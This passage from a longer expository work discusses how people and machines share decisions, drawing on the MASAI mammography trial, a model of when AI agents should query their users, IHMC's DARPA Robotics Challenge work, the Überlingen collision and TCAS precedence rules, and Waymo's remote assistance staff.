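| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and the number of cancers found rose by 29%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Reading time probably fell by less than 44%, because the skipped second readings were of the images least likely to show cancer, which may also be the quickest to read.

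Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, include those the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the underlying counts in the table. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it did. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference.

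The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop between screenings should have been closer to 76. Many of them would probably have come to light later, and some perhaps never, in which case treating them did no good. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. Longer follow-up would show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

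The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from reallocating the second reading and how much from the scores and marks. Removing a second radiologist from low-risk images is unlikely to have found more cancers by itself. The marks may have drawn attention to some, and a high score may have made radiologists look harder. But they didn't simply follow the machine, since they called back only 39% of women in the top 1% of risk, despite instructions to call back all of them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

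The radiologists may also have adapted to the AI during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also describes the first analysis, which covered about 80,000 women and found a 20% increase in cancers detected, just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the final figure may be larger because radiologists got used to the AI and trusted it more. Chance could also explain the increase between the two analyses.

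MASAI's rule gives the machine authority over only the second reading, and at least one radiologist still reads every examination. Unlike learning to defer, the rule doesn't depend on who is reading or how tired they are. This makes it easy to understand and check, but it also means that a radiologist reads low-risk images alone even at the end of a long session. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

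### Several agents and one person

Friday was the only agent asking for its user's attention. People now run several AI agents at once, and each may need an answer that only its user can give. A question worth asking on its own may then delay a more important one. The same happens when driverless taxis share a pool of remote staff.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of tasks, each handled by its own agent and each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching while it waits. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimise the total.

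Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Let p be the initial probability that it is there, and α the probability that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this starts at 30%, falls to 21% after one failure and is about 4% after four. An agent that has asked, has no other work and finds the person unavailable should keep searching as long as

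q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of an answer, and w the cost of each period's delay. The bracket is what a successful search saves: the person's effort in answering and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures.

Having other work to do can make an agent ask sooner. For example, an agent may be buying parts for a manager who hasn't said how long delivery can take. If the agent still has to calculate the suppliers' full prices, it should ask immediately and do the calculation while it waits. If it has finished everything else, it may do better to look through past orders first, because it would have nothing to do while waiting for an answer. In one of the model's examples, adding one unit of work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. The number of questions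 an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, and its agent will probably find the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can supply the answer. The person is always available. The table gives the expected total cost for each question the person could answer first.

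| Tasks | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only tasks A and B, the person should answer A first. Adding C means the person should start with B, even though A and B are unchanged. If the person starts with A, both B and C will probably still need an answer. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, the agent will probably resolve A without help, leaving the person free for C.

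Calculating the best plan for a large group of tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs. For each pair, they calculate how much the total penalty rises when the two tasks share one person instead of each having their own. Suppose two tasks can only wait for an answer, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing raises the total penalty by 2. A central controller adds up these increases when it chooses which assistants ask, which search and which question comes first.

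In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and at most 1.87% more. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. Much of that advantage comes from each agent weighing a search against a question, since a version in which agents did this while ignoring one another cost only about 1% more. Coordination saved more as the group grew, and with 48 tasks it saved 12%.

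The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times, so any difference in cost came from the timing of searches and questions. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination saved an average of 11% compared with agents that ignored one another. That average comes from only ten groups of tasks with widely varying results, but it is close to the 9% the model predicts. Coordination saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

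The model leaves out some of what made Friday's decisions difficult. Its agents can't act on their best guess, so it can't be used to decide when they should stop waiting for a person who doesn't reply. It assumes that the person's answers are always correct, however many questions they answer. It also treats the person's availability in each period as independent of the last, whereas real people tend to answer several questions in one sitting and then become unavailable. The method needs a reasonable estimate of that availability. When the researchers set its estimate of how often the person was free 0.2 too low, the agents that ignored one another slightly outperformed it.

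## Disaster robots and the case for designing interdependence

An assistant that passes a decision about a mammogram or a meeting to a person treats the decision as the same work whoever makes it. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this assumption for automation in general. The first half of their title is a nickname for lists like Fitts's ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that dividing functions by such lists can't improve coordination, because a machine that takes over a function also changes the work that remains, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They conclude that designers should focus less on who does what and more on how people and machines can work together.

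The objection also applies to dynamic allocation, because a system changes the remaining work each time it moves a function during the job. In the simulated descents into Los Angeles, for example, the pilot had the most to do under partial automation.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues reached a similar view after years of building systems with adjustable autonomy, several of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Their article *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) argues that levels of autonomy are an inadequate model for designing human-machine teams because they largely leave out how the members depend on one another. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they add that the main difficulty in dynamic allocation is knowing what to change and when, and that it is hard to predict how a change will affect the whole system. They propose that designers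 start from the dependencies between team members rather than from levels of autonomy.

Their example of a guide dog shows why. The dog navigates for a blind person, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A list of functions would record that navigation had moved to the dog and could easily omit the new job of directing it.

Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard if the work can't go ahead without help. A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds has a hard dependency on a partner for anything heavier. A dependency is soft if help would make the work go better but isn't required, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. They think skill in handling soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, though this is an impression from their own observations.

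### What joint activity requires

The approach draws on *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on language to teams in general. A joint activity is a sustained series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the other does. The parties must agree to work together, be able to predict each other's actions, share common ground, and be able to redirect each other.

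Two people carrying a sofa downstairs meet all four conditions. They have agreed to carry it together, often without saying so, and each expects the other to slow down at the turn. Their common ground includes knowing that the door at the bottom is narrow. Either can tell the other to stop. The common frame of reference that air traffic controllers build is the same kind of common ground.

*Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* (2016) points out that people learn to establish common ground through a lifetime of dealing with others, whereas designers have to build the means into a robot. Coactive design gives designers three requirements. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. Directability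 means that each can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning.

A robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001 met all three with simple equipment. When its software was unsure whether it could drive past an obstacle, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable, and the operator directed the robot by answering. The operator could predict that the robot would ask before going on. If no answer came in time, the robot decided alone, much as Friday did under its five-minute rule.

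Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and that designers should meet the requirements by providing only what the chosen ways of working together need.

### One row of the table

The group applied the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US military's research agency ran to speed up the development of disaster robots. In the first round in 2013, teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot and open the valve. The organisers added a delay of at least half a second to the connection between the operators and the robot.

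IHMC's designers listed the steps of each task and the abilities each step required, as in ordinary task analysis. They then set out, in an interdependence analysis table, the possible pairings of a performer to carry out the step and a supporter to help. They coloured the performer's cell green if the ability was fully reliable, yellow if it sometimes failed, orange if it was insufficient and red if it was absent. They coloured the supporter's cell green if help would make the step more efficient, yellow if it would make the step more reliable, orange if the performer couldn't manage without it and red if no help was possible.

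The operator could recognise the hose easily and the robot couldn't, so the team didn't spend time on recognition software. The robot had to balance itself while stepping, because the operator's corrections would arrive too late. It was less clear which of them should position the hand to grasp the hose, because both could do it and both sometimes failed, so the team supported both pairings.

| | Robot positions the hand | Operator positions the hand |
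|---|---|---|
| Performer's ability | Yellow | Yellow |
| Supporter's help | Yellow: operator corrects the hose's position | Yellow: software works out the joint angles |
| Observability | A virtual hose, drawn over the camera image, shows the position the robot is using | A three-dimensional view shows the hand and hose from any side |
| Predictability | The operator sees the next movement before it happens | A virtual arm turns green if the real arm can reach the position and red if it can't |
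| Directability | The operator drags the virtual hose into place | The operator drags the virtual arm into place |

The operator corrected the position of the virtual hose 34 times over the five hose runs. The operator sent 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm and the other 1% directly to individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five runs would have failed without this direct control. A designer who judged direct joint control by how often operators used it would have removed it.

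### Automating the grasp

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The script kept failing because the robot could not check its grasp, and automatic playback no longer let the operator check it. This is a small example of Dekker and Woods's objection, since automating the movements also disrupted the checking, which nobody had meant to change.

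In the second version, the script paused before each step and showed the operator what would come next. But if the hand was in the wrong place, the operator could only abandon the script and record another. The third version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

In competition, the operator used about ten scripts in each hose run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check the robot's work and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator and robot therefore passed control of the arm back and forth many times in half an hour, each time for a small part of the task, and the operator could see the state of the work at each transfer. The bare recording would have allowed only fully automatic or manual operation.

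Twenty-six teams took part in the virtual round. IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39.

### Forgetting to stand up

The second round, the trials of December 2013, used real robots. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) reports that the team came second despite a fall during the valve task. Atlas had to squat to turn the valves, which pushed its knees to the limit of their strength, and the team knew the right knee was prone to fail. The operators forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked, and the knee collapsed.

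In the table's terms, the operators could make the robot stand up, but not reliably. The robot could have helped, because its software already sensed the load on the knees. Either a warning or a rule that the robot always straightens its legs before its first step would have compensated for the operators' lapse. By the finals, the team had given the job of remembering to a co-pilot, who called out reminders from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice. Two other people planned the run, and a fourth operated the robot.

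The finals took place in California in 2015. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, robots had to carry their own power and complete eight tasks within an hour, while the organisers degraded communications to imitate a disaster. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight.

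IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and scored seven points. It fell from the cinder blocks because the operators ordered a large step down without selecting the posture that such steps needed. They hadn't realised that this step required it, so evidently nothing on their screens alerted them in time. It fell on the stairs because of haste, a programming bug and probably damage from the earlier fall. The next day the team went more slowly, completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and finished second.

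### What went wrong across the teams

Other teams had similar trouble. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the competitors to explain their failures and compared the answers with video. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but trying to finish quickly caused problems for the operators.

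The reviewers attribute a large fraction of the errors to operators but give no percentage. The evidence could hardly support one, because teams volunteered the reports and the reviewers belonged to a competing team. Software bugs that extensive testing had missed also caused errors for three teams, including IHMC, and hardware often failed. In their later version, *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals* (2018), the reviewers conclude that reducing operator errors is the most cost-effective way to improve performance.

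How to reduce them is less clear. Atkeson and colleagues want interfaces that display as little as possible and offer few options, perhaps just a large green button to go and a much larger red one to stop. IHMC's hose runs suggest keeping more options available, since one that operators almost never used saved three of the runs. The reviewers also found that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at several levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them.

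Training probably explains much of the difference. The competitors had practised for months, and IHMC's operators rehearsed several times a day in the final weeks. People with that much practice can use a large set of controls. A fire crew that takes a robot out twice a year would be more likely to pick the wrong control, so it would need a simple interface, with the other controls out of the way but still available.

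The reviewers' own team, WPI-CMU, had software that monitored the robot for signs that it was about to lose its balance. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the software stopped the robot and let a remote operator take over. In the drill task, the robot began to push itself over, the software froze it, and the operator moved it back to a safe posture. The robot didn't fall on either day of the finals. Freezing it gave the operator time to understand the problem before taking control, whereas a pilot doesn't have that time when an autopilot disconnects.

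### What the competition can establish

The virtual round is the best evidence for coactive design. All the teams operated the same simulated robot, and none knew the details of the course beforehand, so IHMC can't have won through better hardware or by preparing for one particular layout. But IHMC also had skilled operators and had put a great deal of work into its walking software, so we can't tell from one team's victory how much was due to the design method.

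The finals are harder to interpret because the teams brought different robots. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue came third, and its leader, Tony Stentz, described its approach in words close to the Fitts list. The Robot Report quotes him as saying that the robot does what it is good at and the human does what the human is good at, and it likens his team's method to IHMC's. Atkeson and colleagues found that the leading Atlas teams divided the work in much the same way. Operators pointed out objects and corrected footsteps, while the robots planned their walking and kept their balance. Teams could evidently arrive at this division without an interdependence table, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented their tools without the method.

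The ranking also depends on what the organisers chose to reward. A robot could fall, be reset by people, and still score well. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot which needs rescuing is useless in a disaster. They say that, of the teams that attempted every task, only their own and Tartan Rescue would have been useful on both days by that standard, which rules out IHMC.

The competition did show that a team can use the method to build a working system in nine months, and that the system can cope with conditions its designers didn't control. IHMC's records of pauses, corrections and recoveries are more informative about the method than the team's ranking, because they show the operator using the supports that the analysis called for. A proper test would give many teams the same robot and randomly assign half of them to use the method.

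### Someone still has to perform the function

Interdependence analysis still allocates functions. Every pairing in the table includes a performer, and Johnson and colleagues compare the pairings to the settings of an adjustable system. The table also identifies the supporter and the information that has to pass between the two. The fall in the valve task shows why the performer still matters. Better displays might have reminded the operators to make the robot stand up, but no person or machine did so before the robot took a step.

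Dekker and Woods are right that moving a function changes the remaining work, and a designer who only checks functions off a list will miss this. Who does what still matters, though, because once a designer has decided which pairings to support, the operator needs to know which one is in use and the robot needs to track it.

Allocation also helps to limit the effort that coordination takes, an issue Johnson and colleagues say their paper doesn't directly address. An interface that supported every possible pairing would be too crowded to use. IHMC could use a rich interface because it had four people in the control room for a single robot. One person supervising several robots would have far less attention for each.

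A person and a robot can also work on the same function at once, as when the operator corrects the hose's position while the robot moves its hand. Even though neither holds the function alone, there has to be a rule about whose instruction prevails, because the arm can go to only one place. In IHMC's scripts, the operator could override the next movement. At the finals, only one of the four people in the control room could send the robot commands, so they could not give it conflicting orders.

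## The Überlingen collision and the rule about whom to obey

An airline crew, unlike IHMC's robot, can receive orders from an air traffic controller and an onboard collision-avoidance system at the same time. On the night of 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend, and seven seconds later their onboard system issued a command to climb. They kept descending and hit a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft, whose crew were descending on their own system's command. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

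In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the collision from flight recorders, cockpit voice recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

### How the system separates two aircraft

The onboard system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), works independently of equipment on the ground. It picks up signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude, and recalculates every second how soon each aircraft will come closest. At high altitude it warns the crew when that time falls to 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a command, officially called a resolution advisory, to change or limit the aircraft's rate of climb or descent. On most aircraft the pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

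If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Where possible, they avoid making the aircraft cross altitudes. At Überlingen, both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was some 50 feet lower, so its crew got the command to descend. If both units choose the same direction, a fixed order of precedence makes the one with the higher transponder address reverse its choice.

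The commands came 36 seconds before the collision. TCAS assumes that pilots respond within five seconds and accelerate gently to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft flown this way climbs or descends about 740 feet in 36 seconds. The table uses that figure for each combination of responses and ignores the original 50 feet.

| Boeing | Tupolev | Vertical distance when they meet |
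|---|---|---|
| Descends | Climbs | 1,480 feet |
| Descends | Stays level | 740 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 740 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 0 feet |

The first row shows what TCAS commanded, and the third shows what the controller intended. BFU concludes that either would have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

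### The last minute

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was the captain and operated the radio. The others were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot, and the copilot had no duties on this flight.

| Seconds left | Controller | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | | The copilot hands control to the captain to go to the lavatory | |
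| 56 | | | The commander sees the Boeing; the display shows it at the same altitude |
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | | The instructor orders the descent before the message ends |
| 36 | | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain responds within about two seconds | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the commander pushes the nose down |
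| 33 | | | The copilot points out the climb command; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | Repeats the order | | The instructor acknowledges it |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 19 | Reports traffic on the Tupolev's right, when the Boeing is on its left | | |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's call | The crew report a TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points this out too |
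| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun their descent when the climb command sounded, and the controller cut short their discussion of it with a second order. Only the copilot seems to have understood how much the command mattered.

TCAS could reverse its commands during an encounter, but the version on both aircraft did so only if the planes were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev never met this condition because they descended at almost the same rate, with less than 100 feet between their altitudes. The designers had restricted reversals because frequent changes would have undermined pilots' trust. The restriction had much the same purpose as the two thresholds that stop an adaptive system from passing work back and forth.

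### A handover without notice

The controller normally performs the function of separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. When TCAS issues a command, that function passes to the TCAS units on the two aircraft and the crews who follow them. International procedures already recognised this in 2002. Once a crew left their assigned altitude to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for separating their aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affected.

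By that wording, the controller in Zurich stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft about half a minute before they collided, but he was not informed. The TCAS function for sending commands to the ground automatically was not yet in use, so he depended on a radio call from the crew. The Boeing's crew called 23 seconds after receiving their command, as soon as the channel was free, but by then he was dealing with an Airbus on another frequency. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and until eight seconds before the collision it showed the Boeing within the normal tolerance of its assigned altitude.

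The BFU doubts that the controller could have worked out a useful new instruction in the time left, even if he had known that both aircraft were descending. An immediate automatic notice of the TCAS commands might still have helped, because he would only have had to stay silent. He repeated his order seven seconds after TCAS issued its commands, while the Tupolev's crew were still discussing which instruction to follow.

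### One controller at two workstations

The controller should have noticed the conflict much earlier. To keep the aircraft properly separated, he needed to order the descent a minute sooner than he did. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest in a lounge out of earshot, an unofficial night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was using two radio frequencies and two screens with different scales, and had to move between them to handle the delayed Airbus.

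Technicians were also changing the computer system that night. The work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screens and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone was faulty. An audible conflict alert went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. Two extra staff were there to help with the technical work, but no one had told the controller why.

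Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. The BFU defends their decision, arguing that a broadcast would have caused confusion and that possibly neither crew was listening to the frequency. Even so, a rule that requires permission from another agent also has to cover what happens when that agent doesn't answer, as the designers of Friday found.

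Zurich had written rules for working alone, which required light traffic, functioning radar and communications, and an operating visual alert. BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* (2004), a set of appendices to the report, reproduces these rules. It also includes a statement from Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, objecting that the report's findings could seem to blame individuals for failures of the system around them. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

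### What the rules said about precedence

In 2002, pilots who wanted to know whether to obey TCAS or the controller would have found several answers. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) said that nothing should stop captains using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. Guidance from Europe's joint aviation authorities said that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but it was not legally binding on either crew.

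The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also said that pilots must follow its commands unless they invoked emergency authority. The Tupolev's manual said that correctly following the controller's instructions was one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and called TCAS an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command. The Boeing operator's manual was clearer. It told crews to start the manoeuvre TCAS commanded immediately and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

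Russia also had a rule for aircraft converging at the same altitude. A captain had to descend if the other aircraft appeared on the left and climb if it appeared on the right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The rule did not apply over Germany, and the BFU considers that right-of-way rules had no practical significance in the collision. But the Russian rule may have made the controller's order to descend seem more natural to a Russian crew.

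The crews had also trained differently, the Boeing's pilots having practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator and the Tupolev's having learned about them in a classroom and a parked aircraft. American practice already gave TCAS priority, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an account on a website for pilots.

### A near miss over Japan and the changes that followed

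Almost the same thing had happened on 31 January 2001 near Yaizu in Japan. A trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend, but gave the flight number of a Boeing 747 from the same airline. The 747's crew began to descend, and TCAS then told them to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time for the 747's captain to dive underneath the DC-10. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

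In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. According to *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020), the exception is when the aircraft faces a more serious danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

The software also changed. Version 7.1, which Europe now requires, is better at recognising when both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction and reversing the commands. Engineers had developed an early form of this change before the Überlingen collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in a simulation that it would have reversed the commands in time to prevent the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new command.

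Version 7.1 also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed", which was easy to misread, with "level off". In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an Airbus A319 that nearly collided with another aircraft because its pilot responded to the old command by climbing much faster.

Airbus went further and enabled its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Automatic execution raised full compliance overall, but compliance fell sharply for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Perhaps pilots were more inclined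 to intervene when the machine steered towards the other aircraft's level. A training programme also improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its commands differently. Its designers model encounters as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Friday used for meetings, and calculate a penalty for each command in advance. The onboard computer then looks up the best command for the situation. Standards for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, date from 2018, but TCAS II was still the usual equipment on airliners in 2025 and 2026. *Performance Assessment of Pilot*, guidance from the airline association IATA on judging responses to TCAS, already has a section on ACAS Xa. The new system still relies on pilots following its commands, so it needs the same rule of precedence.

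### How often pilots follow the commands

Pilots have not followed the rule consistently, even though it is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 commands that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. By the strict industry standard, pilots had followed 38% of those assessed after eight seconds, and 34% of the aircraft were moving in the opposite direction to the one commanded.

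Shieff's reading of the second figure, that a third of the aircraft manoeuvred the wrong way, is misleading. Most of the commands were to level off, and an aircraft climbing fast takes time to stop climbing. Under the strict method, it counts as moving the opposite way even if the pilot is already slowing the climb. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which allows for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement. By this method, 55% of responses were correct and 1% were opposite. The table combines these results into two groups.

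| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270 commands) | Level off (759 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 63% |
| Too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite | 3% | Under 1% |
| Too strong | 3% | 5% |

Pilots rarely do what the Tupolev's crew did, but they often respond weakly or not at all to a command to climb or descend. They responded correctly to only 26% of the commands that were still active after twelve seconds, so slow reactions don't explain the problem. The study didn't investigate pilots' reasons, but some may have seen the other aircraft or known that it was about to level off. Lack of practice may also contribute, since *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of Eurocontrol research, reports that training covers the less common commands only about 30% of the time.

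Fortune (2015) reports an earlier Eurocontrol study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up commands. The studies may have judged responses differently, so the figures don't show whether pilots got worse.

Following the command seems to help. In the closest encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, aircraft whose crews correctly followed a climb or descend command passed, on average, about 460 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with about 280 feet where there was no clear response. These averages come from only seven and 26 cases, respectively.

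### When should a crew disobey?

ICAO's exception for a more serious danger is sound, because a crew should not fly into the ground to avoid another aircraft. The exception can also be written as a fixed order of precedence. The Tupolev's manual already ranked ground-proximity warnings above TCAS commands, and TCAS stops issuing commands close to the ground.

Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker reason to disobey. In 2002, American and German guidance allowed crews to disregard a command if they could see the other aircraft and be sure of avoiding it. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing nearly a minute before the collision, but against a dark sky they couldn't judge its altitude or path. As the German guidance said, a crew that decides not to follow a command should at least not do the opposite. In the first table, staying level leaves 740 feet between the aircraft and moving the wrong way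 leaves none.

Judgement is also risky because each crew has to guess what the other will do. In its dissenting statement, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same frequency and heard the controller order the Tupolev to descend. They might have avoided it by climbing, but if the Tupolev's crew had accepted their copilot's point at the same moment, both aircraft would have climbed.

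Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of its command with probability *d*. The chance that exactly one crew does so, sending both aircraft the same way, is

2*d*(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 3%, as in the European data for climb and descend commands, this is about 6%. Giving crews more discretion would make sense only if they prevented more conflicts by rejecting wrong commands than they created by disobeying correct ones. They are unlikely to manage this, because they have only a few seconds to decide and cannot see the other aircraft's command. A controller resolving a conflict several minutes away has time to question the machine, so the argument for obeying TCAS doesn't extend to a program like SAINTEX.

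A rigid rule to obey TCAS still carries risks. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so if the report is wrong, a crew who obey could fly towards that aircraft. Airliners carry only one TCAS unit, so there is no second one to check it. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The European data do not show how often TCAS gives a wrong command, so they can't be used to estimate how many accidents the rule might cause. They do show that crews commonly fail to follow commands, which the rule is meant to prevent.

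The rule also failed to protect the Boeing's crew, who followed every TCAS command. Improving reversals is a better solution than giving crews more discretion, because the machines can change both crews' commands together. But a reversal works only if pilots obey it after they have already started to manoeuvre the other way. Michalski and Drozdowski recorded five cases in which the second command of an encounter was a reversal and lasted at least eight seconds. By the strict standard, pilots followed two correctly, responded too strongly to one and too weakly to another, and were still moving the wrong way in the remaining case.

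## Driverless taxis that call on remote staff

A driverless taxi can usually stop when it is unsure what to do, whereas an airliner can't stop while its crew decide whom to obey. The taxi's designers can therefore let it call a person for help. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, relies on such calls. The arrangement has failed when many cars called at once and when cars didn't detect that they needed help.

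### How Waymo divides the work

The car performs all the functions of ordinary driving, including steering, braking and avoiding collisions. When it meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the staff don't watch any car continuously and that the car can use or reject their advice. If advice can't get a car moving, Waymo sends a roadside crew or a tow truck.

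In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes much the same division of work for Aurora's driverless trucks. Staff only advise, and a truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's more detailed reply to Markey describes cars sending remote staff questions that range from whether the car is clean to how it should get round an obstacle. A car may send a question even when it could proceed with confidence, and it keeps driving while it waits. It resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. When a person answers, the exchange takes seconds on average, and the person then returns to a pool to wait for a question from any other car. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions,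 police and towing.

In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the average time its staff can spend on each trip. Its 400,000 trips a week come to about 2,400 an hour, and 70 people working without pause provide 4,200 minutes an hour, so they can spend at most about 1.8 minutes per trip. This weekly average doesn't show how busy they are at peak times.

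### Advice and remote steering

The companies differ in how far their remote staff can go.

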